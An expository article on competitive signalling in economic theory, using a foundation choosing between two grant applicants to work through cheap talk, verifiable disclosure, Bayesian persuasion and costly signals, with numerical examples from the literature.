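# Competitive signalling: two senders with independent, identically distributed qualities

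## Two proposers, one choice, and how they can communicate

Competitive signalling, a subject in economic theory, deals with situations in which several people make offers to one person, who can accept only one and depends on them for most of what she knows about the offers. Examples include firms bidding for a contract and candidates for a single post. Each contestant wants to be chosen whether or not he deserves it, and the chooser knows this. The theory is about how much she still learns from them.

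The running example is a foundation that has money for one grant and two research teams applying for it. Each project is either good or bad, and the programme officer who decides cannot tell which by looking. *Limited Capacity in Project Selection* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2015) models almost exactly this situation, with applicants who run pilot studies to support their proposals. In a Queen's University working paper, Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton describe "challenge funds", which make applicants compete for grants, as commonplace among donor agencies and foundations.

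Each team is a *sender* ("he") and the officer is the *receiver* ("she"). A project's *quality*, q, is 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and the officer's payoff is the quality of the project she funds. A sender gets 1 if he wins the grant and 0 if he loses, so a team with a bad project wants the grant as much as a team with a good one.

The officer's *prior*, p, is her belief that a project is good before she hears anything. Here p = 0.3 for both teams, and everybody knows it. Her *posterior*, x, is her belief after she has seen a team's message or test result. She funds the team with the higher posterior and tosses a coin if they tie. In the basic case she always funds one of them, because a bad project brings her neither gain nor loss. Boleslavsky and Cotton also allow a bad project to bring a loss. If a good project brings a gain of 3 and a bad one a loss of 1, funding is worthwhile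 only when 3x is at least 1 − x, that is, when x is at least 1/4. This cut-off is the *acceptance threshold*, t, which is 0 in the basic case.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. When information is hidden, *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) also requires the receiver's beliefs to follow from the senders' actual strategies by Bayes' rule wherever possible. So the officer cannot be systematically fooled. If every team writes that its project is excellent, she knows that every team writes this, and her belief stays at 0.3.

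### Independent and identically distributed

The basic case assumes that the two qualities are independent and identically distributed (*i.i.d.*). These two assumptions play different roles in the model.

Independence means that one team's quality carries no information about the other's. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, prove that if each team also generates its evidence separately, B's result does not change the officer's belief about A. The probability of a given pair of results splits into a factor that involves only A and a factor that involves only B. B's factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of her belief about A, so it cancels. If A's pilot study has brought her to 0.6, she stays at 0.6 whether B's pilot succeeds or fails. Teja and colleagues stress that the teams still compete. B's result matters to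 A because 0.6 beats a belief of 0.1 about B but loses to 0.9. Independence would fail if both projects relied on the same unproven laboratory technique, since a success for B would then be good news about A.

Because the qualities are identically distributed, both teams have the same prior, but their projects can still differ in quality. With p = 0.3, both projects are good with probability 0.09, both are bad with probability 0.49, and one is good and the other bad with probability 0.42. If A's prior were 0.5 and B's 0.3, A would win by default, and B would have to produce evidence to have a chance.

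Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg (2021), in *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals*, call two firms with i.i.d. qualities a very standard assumption in this literature. Modellers make it more for tractability than for realism. Applicants to one programme often share methods, and one of them usually has the better track record. Boleslavsky and Cotton keep the qualities independent but allow one proposal to look more promising than the other from the start.

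### What a test can do to a belief

Take 100 projects like these, 30 good and 70 bad, and put them all through the same pilot study. Suppose that 24 of the good ones pass and 16 of the bad ones do too. Of the 40 that pass, 24 are good, so a pass takes the officer's belief from 0.3 to 24/40 = 0.6. Of the 60 that fail, 6 are good, so a failure takes it down to 0.1. This is Bayes' rule, which in general form reads

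x = p · P(result if good) / [p · P(result if good) + (1 − p) · P(result if bad)].

For a pass, that is 0.3 × 0.8 divided by 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 16/70, or 0.24/0.40.

The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30, which is the prior. The average must equal the prior because the study only sorts the 100 projects into piles, and however well it sorts them, 30 are still good. Little makes the same point from the officer's side. If she expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should raise it now, before seeing any. He shows that the average posterior equals the prior for free messages as well as for tests, in any equilibrium, whether or not the senders tell the truth.

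So no sender can make a rational receiver more optimistic on average, and one who wants some chance of a high posterior has to accept some chance of a low one. But he may be able to choose the pattern, such as a few very convincing passes or many lukewarm ones. The pattern matters because the officer's decision changes abruptly when one posterior overtakes another or crosses a threshold. This is why even a sender with no rival can gain by choosing his test well, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion*.

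They also proved the converse, which does a great deal of work in this field: any distribution of posteriors whose average is the prior comes from some test. The proof is a recipe. Suppose a team would like the officer to end at 0 half the time, at 0.5 with probability 0.4, and at 1 with probability 0.1. The average is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the wish is a feasible one. To find how often a good project should get each result, multiply the posterior by its probability and divide by 0.3:

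- result "0": never
- result "0.5": 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 2/3
- result "1": 1 × 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3

For a bad project, the chance of each grade is the grade's overall probability times one minus its posterior, divided by 0.7, which gives 5/7, 2/7 and 0. Among the 100 projects, this test puts 50 bad ones in the bottom grade, 20 good and 20 bad in the middle, and 10 good ones at the top. Boleslavsky and Cotton prove the same result for their contest, so they can ignore the details of pilot studies and treat each team as choosing a distribution of posteriors with mean 0.3.

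An uninformative test leaves the officer's belief at 0.3. A fully revealing test, called *full disclosure*, moves it to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 with probability 0.7. One test is *more informative* than another if it is at least as useful to every decision maker, whatever her stakes. This ordering goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. When quality is either good or bad, the more informative test is the one whose posteriors are more dispersed around the same mean. The three-grade test is more informative than the pass-or-fail one, but many pairs of tests cannot be ranked.

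Even if no pilot study reveals quality perfectly, the teams can be modelled as having every test available. Kamenica and Gentzkow do this by redefining what the receiver wants to know. If "good" means "would pass the best study anyone could run", full disclosure is possible by definition. This seems reasonable for a single sender, and it extends to two as long as each team's best study is informative only about its own project.

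### Four ways to communicate

The averaging condition holds however the teams communicate, but the spreads of posteriors they can produce depend on what they know, what they can fake and at what cost, and whether they can commit in advance.

With *cheap talk*, the team knows its quality and writes a letter that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, proves nothing and commits nobody. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model, in which one sender's interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. The sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the reports become more informative as their interests become more similar. A letter can be credible only if the sender and receiver have some interests in common, and a team that cares only about winning has none in common with the officer.

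Suppose instead that the team already has the data from its pilot. It can withhold them but cannot forge them, and the officer can check whatever it shows her. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits this approach, known as verifiable disclosure, to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In Little's simplest version, a team can either reveal its true quality or stay silent. A bad team then cannot imitate a good one that reveals its quality, and the officer must decide what to infer from silence.

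In *Bayesian persuasion*, the team files a protocol with the foundation before it knows the outcome, and the officer receives the result whatever it is. In Kamenica's (2019) *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, the sender picks a test, the receiver sees which test he picked, and only then does chance determine the quality and the result. The team's commitment matters more than its ignorance. Kamenica gives the example of a school that may already know every student's ability, but whose grades still fit the model if it makes its grading policy public and sticks to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to drug trials, whose sponsors must submit the design to the regulator in advance.

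Commitment is the strongest of the assumptions and the most disputed. Little thinks that models built on it are used well beyond the cases they suit, and that they explain little about political campaigns, partisan media or lobbying. He grants that their conclusions partly hold when the sender can sometimes break his word. The assumption seems reasonable for a pilot study with a registered protocol, but not for a conversation over coffee.

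The last possibility is a *costly signal*, which costs a bad team more than a good one. The original example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, in which able workers get degrees because studying is easier for them, and employers can infer ability from the degree even if the courses taught nothing useful. Suppose, following Little's version, that winning is worth 1, and that preparing an elaborate application costs a good team 0.4 and a bad team 1.2. If a lone applicant always wins by submitting one, a good team gains 0.6 from doing so, while a bad team would lose 0.2 and so doesn't prepare one. The game also has an equilibrium in which the officer would not treat an elaborate application as a sign of quality, so nobody prepares one and she learns nothing. A rival complicates the game, because an elaborate application then gives a team only a chance of winning the grant.

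The word "signalling" has several meanings in this literature. Kamenica reserves "signaling games" for Spence's costly kind and lists cheap talk and verifiable messages separately. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) defines the term broadly enough to include all three. Writers on Bayesian persuasion call the test itself a "signal". Here, "competitive signalling" has the broad sense and covers all four ways of communicating, and "test" means what the persuasion literature calls a "signal".

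### The floor and the ceiling

If the officer learns nothing, she tosses a coin and funds a good project with probability 0.30. If she learns both qualities exactly, she funds a good project unless both are bad, so her probability of funding a good one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

She gets at least 0.30 in equilibrium, because she can always ignore the letters, and at most 0.51, because no information can help her when both projects are bad. Teja and colleagues prove the same upper bound, one minus the chance that both projects are bad, for a receiver who loses by backing a bad project and may reject both.

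The gap of 0.21 comes entirely from the 42 cases in 100 where the projects differ, because a coin flip leads to the wrong choice in half of them. So however the teams communicate, the officer's payoff is 0.51 minus the probability that she funds the bad project and turns away a good one. Banerjee and colleagues use a similar measure, the probability that the chooser picks the worse product.

The tests from the pilot-study example give an intermediate case. If both teams use the pass-or-fail study, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the officer's expected payoff is 0.64 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.42.

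| Test that both teams use | Officer's expected quality | Chance of funding the worse project |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Pass or fail (posteriors 0.6 and 0.1) | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Three grades (posteriors 0, 0.5 and 1) | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Fully revealing | 0.51 | 0 |

The two tests in the middle are arbitrary. A team that wants to win might choose a very different test, or might not be able to commit to one at all. The question is where between 0.30 and 0.51 the officer ends up when each team decides what to send her, knowing that the other is doing the same.

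## Claims that cost nothing to make

If the two teams can only write letters, each cares only about winning, and the foundation runs the competition once, the officer ends at 0.30, the bottom of her range. Suppose that both teams are honest and the officer believes them. A team that admits its project is bad wins only if its rival's project is also bad and it wins the coin toss, which has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If the same team claims its project is good, it beats a bad rival and ties with a good one, so it wins with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A team with a bad project will therefore lie, so the officer has no reason to believe a letter that claims a good project.

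This argument rules out only complete honesty. A slightly longer one also rules out all subtler schemes, such as using a graded vocabulary or having bad teams admit they are bad half the time.

### Why no letter can help

In any equilibrium, the chance that a given letter from team A wins depends on the letter, on what B writes and on how the officer reacts. It doesn't depend on A's quality, because the officer can't see that quality and B's letter carries no information about it. A good A and a bad A therefore rank the possible letters in the same order. Both send only letters with the highest chance of winning, so every letter A ever sends has the same chance. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, build a general theory on this kind of equality, which applies to any sender who cares only about what the receiver does.

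Now suppose that A's letters carry some information. The officer's belief about A averages 0.3, so some letters leave it above 0.3 and others below. Let H be the highest belief that A's letters produce and L the lowest. No letter of B's can leave her belief about B strictly between L and H. If one did, A would win against it with the H letter and lose with the L letter. A higher belief never does worse against any other letter, so A would win more often overall with the H letter, which contradicts the requirement that the two letters win equally often. B's letters therefore produce only beliefs at or below L or at or above H, and they produce some of each because they also average 0.3. The same reasoning with the teams swapped shows that A's letters produce no belief strictly inside B's range. The two ranges therefore coincide, and every letter from either team leaves the officer's belief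 at L or H.

Sometimes both teams will send an H letter, and one of them has to win. Suppose A sometimes wins these contests. With an H letter, A then wins against every L letter from B and some of B's H letters. With an L letter, A never wins against an H letter and at best wins against every L letter. So A wins more often with an H letter, which again contradicts the equality. If A never wins when both send an H letter, B always does, and the same contradiction arises for B. The letters must therefore carry no information.

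Letting the officer refuse both teams doesn't make the letters informative. If she accepts only teams she rates at 1/4 or higher, a letter that left her estimate of team A below 1/4 would never win. A would switch to any letter that sometimes won, so none of its letters could ever win. But A's best letter would raise her estimate above 0.3. B's letters leave her estimate of B at 0.3 on average, so they cannot all beat A's best letter, and it would sometimes win.

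Babbling is always an equilibrium, as Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture slides. If the officer ignores letters, a team loses nothing by writing the same one whatever its quality, and if every team does so, she is right to ignore them. Here it is the only equilibrium. The pilot study moved her belief to 0.6 or 0.1 only because the team could not choose the result. A pass wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and a failure with probability 0.3, so a team that could pick its result after seeing its data would always pick a pass.

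The rivalry causes the trouble here, more than the lack of proof. If one director ran both projects, knew both qualities and was equally happy whichever one the foundation funded, she could name the better project. The officer would follow the advice, because the named project is good with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.09, and the director has no reason to mislead her. Lipnowski and Ravid study a similar case, in which a seller with several products wants to make a sale and doesn't mind which product sells. They find that the seller can do no better with cheap talk than to name the best product. With the same facts and free messages, the officer moves from the floor to the ceiling once nobody prefers one project to the other.

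### Senders who also want the better project to win

In *Competitive cheap talk*, Li, Rantakari and Yang (2016) consider two senders who share some of the receiver's interests but favour their own projects. In one of their examples, an economics department has a single post to fill. One committee knows how good the best microeconomist on offer is, and another knows the same about the best macroeconomist. Each committee wants a good colleague but would rather have one from its own field. The chair, a labour economist, only wants the better of the two candidates but cannot judge either.

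Each project's quality in this model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the two qualities are independent. The receiver must choose one project and gets its quality. Each sender also gets the quality of the chosen project, plus a bonus b, his own-project bias, if the project is his. The receiver expects 1/2 without information and 2/3 with full information, which is the average of the larger of the two qualities.

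No sender can credibly state his exact quality. Suppose the receiver believed exact figures and sender A, with b = 0.05, had a project worth 0.60. He would prefer his own project to any rival worth less than 0.65, so he would report 0.65. If she learned to subtract 0.05, he would add 0.10, and no convention of this sort is stable.

A can credibly give only a range for his quality. A letter's value to him is his chance of winning with it times (q + b), plus whatever he gets when B wins. Raising his quality by 0.1 raises a letter's value by 0.1 times its chance of winning, so it favours the letters that win more often. If a sender of quality 0.4 thinks a strong letter is worth sending, so does a sender of quality 0.5. Senders therefore sort themselves by quality into adjoining intervals, one for each letter. The scheme is stable because the next letter up is a big step. If A sent it, he would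 beat projects that are on average much better than his own, and he shares in the loss.

Two letters from the same sender differ in practice only if some letter from the other sender beats one and loses to the other. So, as long as no two letters tie, the receiver's ranking of all the letters, by the average quality in each letter's interval, must alternate between the senders, A, B, A, B and so on. The number of letters can therefore differ by at most one between the senders.

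Li and colleagues have an example with biases of 0.02 for A and 0.05 for B. Each sender has three letters:

| Place in the ranking | Sender | Quality between | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | A | 0 and 0.072 | 0.036 |
| 2 | B | 0 and 0.184 | 0.092 |
| 3 | A | 0.072 and 0.396 | 0.234 |
| 4 | B | 0.184 and 0.648 | 0.416 |
| 5 | A | 0.396 and 1 | 0.698 |
| Highest | B | 0.648 and 1 | 0.824 |

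These cut-offs come from four indifference conditions. Consider A when his quality is exactly at his lower cut-off. His lowest letter always loses, and his middle letter wins only against B's lowest. So his choice between them matters only if B has sent that lowest letter, in which case B's project is worth 0.092 on average. A is indifferent when his own quality plus 0.02 equals 0.092, that is, at 0.072. The other three work the same way:

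- A's upper cut-off, against B's middle letter: 0.396 + 0.02 = 0.416
- B's lower cut-off, against A's middle letter: 0.184 + 0.05 = 0.234
- B's upper cut-off, against A's highest letter: 0.648 + 0.05 = 0.698

The numbers can be found by placing all four cut-offs on one line between 0 and 1. Each condition puts a cut-off below the midpoint of its two neighbours by the amount of the sender's bias, so the gap above the cut-off is wider than the gap below it by twice that bias. If the first gap is g, the others are g + 0.04, g + 0.14, g + 0.18 and g + 0.28. They add up to 5g + 0.64, which must equal 1, so g = 0.072. The gaps are 0.072, 0.112, 0.212, 0.252 and 0.352, and because they widen towards the top, the letters are least precise about the best projects.

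The receiver's payoff also follows from the gaps. She can choose the worse project only when both qualities fall in the same gap. For a gap of width w this has probability w², and the average loss is then w/6, so the total loss is the sum of w³/6 over all the gaps. Here the total is 0.012, so with biases this small she expects 0.655 from talk alone, close to the 0.667 she could get if the senders proved their qualities.

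### The sure option and the give-up option

In this example, B's highest letter wins whatever A writes. Li and colleagues call such a letter the *sure option*. A's lowest letter loses whatever B writes, which makes it the *give-up option*. When no two letters tie, as here, one letter ranks highest and another lowest, so some sender holds each option, and one sender can hold both. If the receiver tosses a coin between equally strong letters, the letters can still be informative even when neither sender has a sure option or a give-up option.

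The receiver does best if the less biased sender, A, holds the sure option. Her loss grows with the cube of each gap, so the widest gap, at the top, matters most. The sender who holds the sure option also has the highest cut-off, and the top gap exceeds the one below it by twice his bias. In the example the more biased sender, B, holds the sure option, so the example is not her best equilibrium. If A holds the sure option and B the give-up option, the cut-offs are 0.196 and 0.672 for A and 0.048 and 0.384 for B, and she expects 0.6551 instead of 0.6548. If A holds both options, a sixth gap is possible. The cut-offs are then 0.007, 0.200 and 0.673 for A and 0.053 and 0.387 for B, and she expects 0.6553.

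These differences are tiny, but they are easier to see with larger biases. With biases of 0.10 and 0.21, there is an equilibrium in which each sender has two messages and the more biased one gets the sure option. The receiver's expected payoff is 0.611. It rises to 0.620 in another equilibrium, where the more biased sender babbles and the less biased one reports only whether his project is above 0.4. The receiver therefore gets more useful information from fewer messages.

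The senders may disagree with the receiver about which equilibrium is better. A wins with probability 0.52 in the six-gap equilibrium, which the receiver prefers, and B wins with probability 0.55 in the original example. Counting the bonus, B expects 0.682 in the example and 0.679 in the six-gap equilibrium. This is why Li and colleagues find that no ranking of the equilibria suits everyone, unlike in the usual result with a single sender. In their model, when one sender becomes less biased, both senders' letters become more precise. The less biased sender never has fewer letters than the other in the equilibrium that is best for the receiver.

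They also show that it makes essentially no difference whether the senders write simultaneously, write in turn, or one of them makes the decision. Take the six-gap equilibrium and suppose that B writes first. If B sends his highest letter, his project is worth 0.693 on average, and A, having read it, wants his own project to win if it is worth more than 0.673. This is also A's highest cut-off when the two write simultaneously, because his two highest letters differ only in whether they beat B's highest letter, so he chooses between them as if he knew B had sent it. His other cut-offs match B's other letters in the same way. If the receiver lets A decide and tells B to write to him, A applies the same three cut-offs, so B faces the same problem as before. The less biased sender therefore in effect has a veto, and a chair who knows which committee is less partisan can let it decide after hearing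 from the other.

### A third sender with the same bias

When the biases are equal the receiver has no reason to favour anyone, and she can toss a coin between equally strong letters. Suppose that each sender has two letters, "high" and "low", and switches between them at a quality of a. Writing "high" instead of "low" raises a sender's chance of winning by one half whatever his rival writes. Against "low" he wins outright instead of tying, and against "high" he ties instead of losing. So on average he displaces an average rival project, which is worth 1/2. He is indifferent when a + b = 1/2, and the cut-off is

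a = 1/2 − b.

At b = 0.4 the cut-off is 0.10, so senders write a "low" letter only for the worst tenth of projects. The receiver then expects a project of quality 0.545, compared with 0.5 with no information. At b = 0.5 or more, even a sender with a worthless project prefers it to an average rival project, so the letters become uninformative.

Now add a third sender with the same bias. Writing "high" no longer has the same effect in every case. If both rivals write "low", it raises his chance of winning from 1/3 to 1. If one of them writes "high", it raises his chance from 0 to 1/2, and if both do, from 0 to 1/3. Weighting each case by its probability and by the average quality of the project he would displace gives the condition

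b = (1 − 3a²) / (2 + 2a).

At b = 0.4 this gives a = 0.157. The third sender makes the letters more informative. The project that a sender displaces is now more likely to be one whose own sender wrote "high", so it is worth 0.557 on average instead of 0.5, and a sender with a poor project is more willing to stand aside. The receiver's payoff rises to 0.577. Very little of that gain comes from the extra project itself, because her payoff would have been only 0.55 if the cut-off had stayed at 0.10.

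A third sender doesn't extend the range of biases at which talk is possible. As a approaches zero, the formula gives b = 1/2, the same as with two senders.

### Senders who can wait for a better project

In 2021 Banerjee and colleagues knew of no other work on competition in a cheap-talk setting. But the same journal had already published Schmidbauer's *Multi-period competitive cheap talk with highly biased experts* (2017), which reaches the opposite conclusion about adding rivals. His senders get nothing when a rival wins, and in a single round they all promote their projects regardless of quality, for any number of senders. However, the receiver can reject everybody, and then each sender draws a new, independent project and the contest runs again. A sender who wins gets the value of his own project, so he has a reason to hold back a poor one, because winning with it now gives up the chance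 of winning with a better one later.

Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman (2025), in *Project selection with biased advice*, reduce the model to two values to test it in a laboratory. Each project is worth h with probability p and a smaller amount l otherwise, and nobody minds waiting. Suppose all n senders are honest. The receiver picks at random among those who report a high project, and if nobody does, she rejects every project. She eventually picks a high project, and each sender is equally likely to have proposed it, so each expects h/n before the draws.

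A sender who has drawn a low project and admits it gets something only if all his rivals have low projects too, in which case the contest goes on. This happens with probability (1 − p)^(n−1), and admitting it is worth h(1 − p)^(n−1)/n to him.

If he lies, he wins l with some probability w. To find w, note that the chance that one particular sender has a high project and wins with it is p × w, because an honest high report wins as often as a false one. Summed over n senders this must equal the chance that at least one of them has a high project, so npw = 1 − (1 − p)^n. Honesty is an equilibrium when lw is no more than h(1 − p)^(n−1)/n. Substituting for w, and using the fact that 1 − (1 − p)^n equals p times the sum of (1 − p)^j for j from 0 to n − 1, gives

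l ≤ h(1 − p)^(n−1) / [1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(n−1)].

With p = 0.3 and h = 1, the condition becomes much stricter as rivals join:

| Senders (n) | Value of admitting a low project | Chance of winning by lying | Highest l at which honesty holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.850 | 0.412 |
| 3 | 0.163 | 0.730 | 0.224 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.633 | 0.135 |

If a low project is worth 0.3, two rivals can be honest but three cannot. When two rivals are honest, the receiver always gets a high project, after about two rounds on average. If they babble and she accepts a project immediately, her expected payoff is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

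A team that gets the same prize whatever its quality has l = h, and the table shows that it will never be honest once it has a rival, however many rounds there are. The chance to wait helps only if the sender also loses something by winning with a bad project, as a division manager does if his budget depends on his project's profits.

Honesty is easier to sustain when high projects are rare. With two senders, the highest l that allows honesty is 0.33 when p = 0.5, 0.41 when p = 0.3 and 0.47 when p = 0.1, because a sender who steps back is less likely to lose out to a rival with a high project in the same round. Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues note that a reputational penalty for lying would relax the condition by exactly the size of the penalty, and that risk aversion would tighten it.

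An earlier version of the paper, Schmidbauer's (2016) *Multi-period competitive cheap talk with very biased experts*, works out the case in which quality can take a whole range of values. In an equilibrium where all the senders matter equally, they recommend their projects above some threshold and withdraw them below it. There are only two letters. Every sender above the threshold wants to win now, and so would always use whichever letter made the strongest claim. The threshold s solves

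s = δF(s)^(n−1) / (1 − δF(s)^n) × ∫ q dF(q), taken over qualities above s,

where F(s) is the chance that a project falls below s, and δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. For the uniform qualities of Li and colleagues, with two senders and δ = 1, the right-hand side comes to s/2, so the only solution is s = 0. These senders babble even though they can wait. A lone sender with uniform qualities does better. With δ = 0.8 he withdraws any project worth less than 0.5, and the receiver expects 0.625 instead of 0.5.

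Two or more rivals need a more lopsided distribution, in which most projects are poor but a few are very good, or in which most are close to one extreme or the other. Schmidbauer's example has an average quality of 0.5, most projects near 0 or near 1, and δ = 0.7:

| Senders | Threshold | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.484 | 0.691 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.568 |
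| 5 or more | 0 | 0.500 |

A second sender helps here because the receiver finds an acceptable project sooner, and delay substantially reduces her payoff at δ = 0.7. With more than two senders, the loss from the falling threshold outweighs the gain from extra speed. Speed matters little to patient players, and when δ is about 0.82 or higher, each additional sender in this example leaves the receiver no better off and usually worse off. Schmidbauer proves that, for any distribution, a sufficiently patient receiver does best in an equilibrium where she listens to a single sender.

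She can do this even if several apply, because a sender she ignores may as well babble. In the two-value example with l = 0.3, an officer with three applicants can disregard one and get honest letters from the other two. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026), which compares cheap talk with costly misreporting, notes that a receiver can always use one sender's message and ignore the other's. So any outcome possible with one sender remains possible with two, and no theorem can show that a rival helps in every equilibrium. The finding that rivals make honesty harder therefore applies only to equilibria in which she pays attention to all of them.

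A better outside option can also hurt the receiver. In the example above with one sender, an outside option worth 0.6 makes waiting pointless for her. The sender knows that there will be no next round, so he promotes everything and she takes her 0.6. With an outside option worth 0.4, she would have expected 0.691, because the sender would have believed that she would wait. She may also gain by offering more places. In Schmidbauer (2019), *Budget selection when agents compete*, a receiver sometimes chooses a larger budget than she otherwise would, and accepts that some unprofitable projects will get through, because senders are more candid when places are less scarce.

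### Why the models disagree about numbers

In both models a sender with a poor project compares winning with stepping aside, but his reasons for stepping aside differ. In the model of Li and colleagues, he gets the quality of whichever project wins. More rivals make the winning project better, so stepping aside becomes more attractive. At b = 0.4, the average quality of the project he would displace rises from 0.5 with two senders to 0.557 with three.

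In Schmidbauer's model, a sender gets nothing from a rival's success, so he admits to a low project only in the hope of another round. More rivals make another round less likely and reduce his chance of winning it. In the two-value case with p = 0.3, admitting to a low project is worth 0.35 with one rival and 0.163 with two. His chance of winning by lying falls much less steeply, from 0.85 to 0.73.

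Which model fits depends on what the losers get. Two departments of one university may well care about its reputation, in which case adding a third could improve the advice the provost receives. Independent teams that can apply again next year are closer to Schmidbauer's senders, and an officer who invites more of them to write may learn less from each. If the teams cannot apply again and gain nothing when another team wins, their claims carry no information.

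### Projects that differ from the start

If senders care only about winning and there is a single round, letters still can't affect the officer's choice when the priors are unequal, though they may carry some information. If A's prior is 0.5 and B's is 0.3, the officer funds A every time. Letters can be informative only if no letter from B ever makes him look better than A, whichever letter A sends. The officer gets 0.5, compared with 0.65 under full information.

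Senders with some interest in the winner's quality can still communicate when one project has better prospects. The indifference conditions keep the same form, except that each sender averages over his rival's distribution instead of his own. Let A's quality be uniform between 0 and 1, B's uniform between 0.4 and 1.4, and each sender's bias 0.15. In one equilibrium, A switches from "low" to "high" at 0.3 and B at 0.5, since 0.3 + 0.15 is B's average quality when he writes "low" and 0.5 + 0.15 is A's average quality when he writes "high". B loses only when he writes "low" and A writes "high", which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The receiver's expected quality is 0.914, compared with 0.9 if she always chooses B and 0.936 with full information.

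Listening to only one sender would not work in this example. If she consulted only B, he would never step aside, because even his worst project plus the bias is worth 0.55 to him, more than A's average of 0.5. If she consulted only A, he would claim superiority whenever his project was worth more than 0.75. Such projects average 0.875, less than the 0.9 she expects from B, so she would ignore him.

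For two senders, Li and colleagues settle who should hold the sure option, but they leave open the case of three senders with unequal biases. With two, each cut-off decides the contest against a single letter from a single rival, so the letters alternate and the gaps can be computed one after another. With three, a sender who moves up a letter may overtake either rival, depending on which of them wrote the stronger letter. His cut-off depends on both rivals' intervals, and the simple alternation no longer determines the ranking.

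## Tests chosen in advance by two senders with the same prior

Letters fail because a team can choose what to claim after it has seen its data. Suppose both teams commit to their tests in advance, as in Bayesian persuasion. The results will now change the receiver's beliefs, but each team still designs its test to win. With a single applicant, the test may be no more useful for the receiver's decision than a letter.

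### One sender and a fixed threshold

Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate the single-sender case with a prosecutor and a judge. The prior probability that a defendant is guilty is 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when her posterior probability of guilt is at least 1/2. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction, whatever the truth.

If the prosecutor presents no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation settles every case, she convicts the 30 defendants in 100 who are guilty. He does better with an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and 3 in 7 of the innocent. Of every 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, so the judge's posterior probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is exactly 1/2, and she convicts all 60.

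The judge knows how the investigation works but gains nothing from it. Half of the defendants she convicts are guilty, and none of those she acquits are (Rosenthal 2025, *Data-Driven Persuasion*). Her verdict is therefore right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

The prosecutor can win at most 60 convictions, whatever the test. With a threshold t, the chance of success at a posterior x is 0 if x is below t and 1 otherwise, so it never exceeds x/t. The average posterior always equals the prior p, so the overall chance of success is at most p/t, which here is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The best test produces only the posteriors 0 and t, because these are the only points where the chance of success equals x/t.

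Boleslavsky and Cotton obtain the same result for a foundation that has enough money for every applicant. The foundation must fund a team when it is exactly indifferent, because otherwise the team would aim slightly above the threshold. If the prior already reaches the threshold, the team needs no evidence, and many tests serve it equally well. Boleslavsky and Cotton select the uninformative one, because it would be the only equilibrium if evidence had even a tiny cost. In the basic case t is 0, so a lone team always gets the grant and the officer expects 0.30.

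### Why a predictable result loses

With two teams and one grant, each team has to beat the other team's posterior instead of a fixed threshold. Suppose neither team runs an informative study. Both posteriors are then 0.30, and each team wins half the time. Team A can switch to a study that shows its project is bad about 3 times in 100 and otherwise raises the officer's belief to 0.31. Team A then wins unless the study shows its project is bad, so its probability of winning is 0.30/0.31, or about 0.97.

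An informative study is just as vulnerable if the rival can predict its possible results. Suppose both teams use the pass-or-fail study that leads to 0.6 with probability 0.4 and to 0.1 otherwise. Team A can instead choose a study that leads to 0.61 with probability 0.38 and to 0.11 with probability 0.62, which also averages 0.30. A's better result always wins, and its worse result wins whenever B fails. A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.6 = 0.752.

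*Choosing Fair Lotteries to Defeat the Competition* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) gives a two-round example of this leapfrogging. Alice and Bob each have 10 chips, may place any fair bet, and care only about ending with more chips than the other. If Alice keeps her 10 chips, Bob should take a bet that pays 11 with probability 10/11 and 0 otherwise. Alice should then switch to a bet that pays 12 with probability 9/11 and 1 otherwise, so that she wins 83% of the time.

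The same argument rules out any posterior below 1, including 0, that has positive probability in both teams' tests. A team could raise that posterior slightly and win all the contests it used to tie, with only a small adjustment elsewhere to keep its average posterior equal to the prior. So if the teams use the same test in equilibrium, they can tie only at a posterior of 1.

### Why the chance of winning is a straight line

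Let W(x) be the chance that a team wins when the officer's posterior about it is x, given its rival's test. Suppose A's test has three grades, which lead to posteriors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Of every 100 projects with the middle grade, 30 are good. A could split these 100 into two groups of 50, one with 5 good projects and the other with 25, which would lead to posteriors of 0.1 and 0.5. A would gain from this split if W(0.3) were below the average of W(0.1) and W(0.5), and would gain from merging equal numbers from the outer grades if W(0.3) were above it. In equilibrium A gains from neither change, so W(0.3) equals the average.

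The argument works for any three posteriors, with weights that depend on the distances between them, so W is a straight line over all the posteriors that A uses. Wagman and Conitzer prove this in general.

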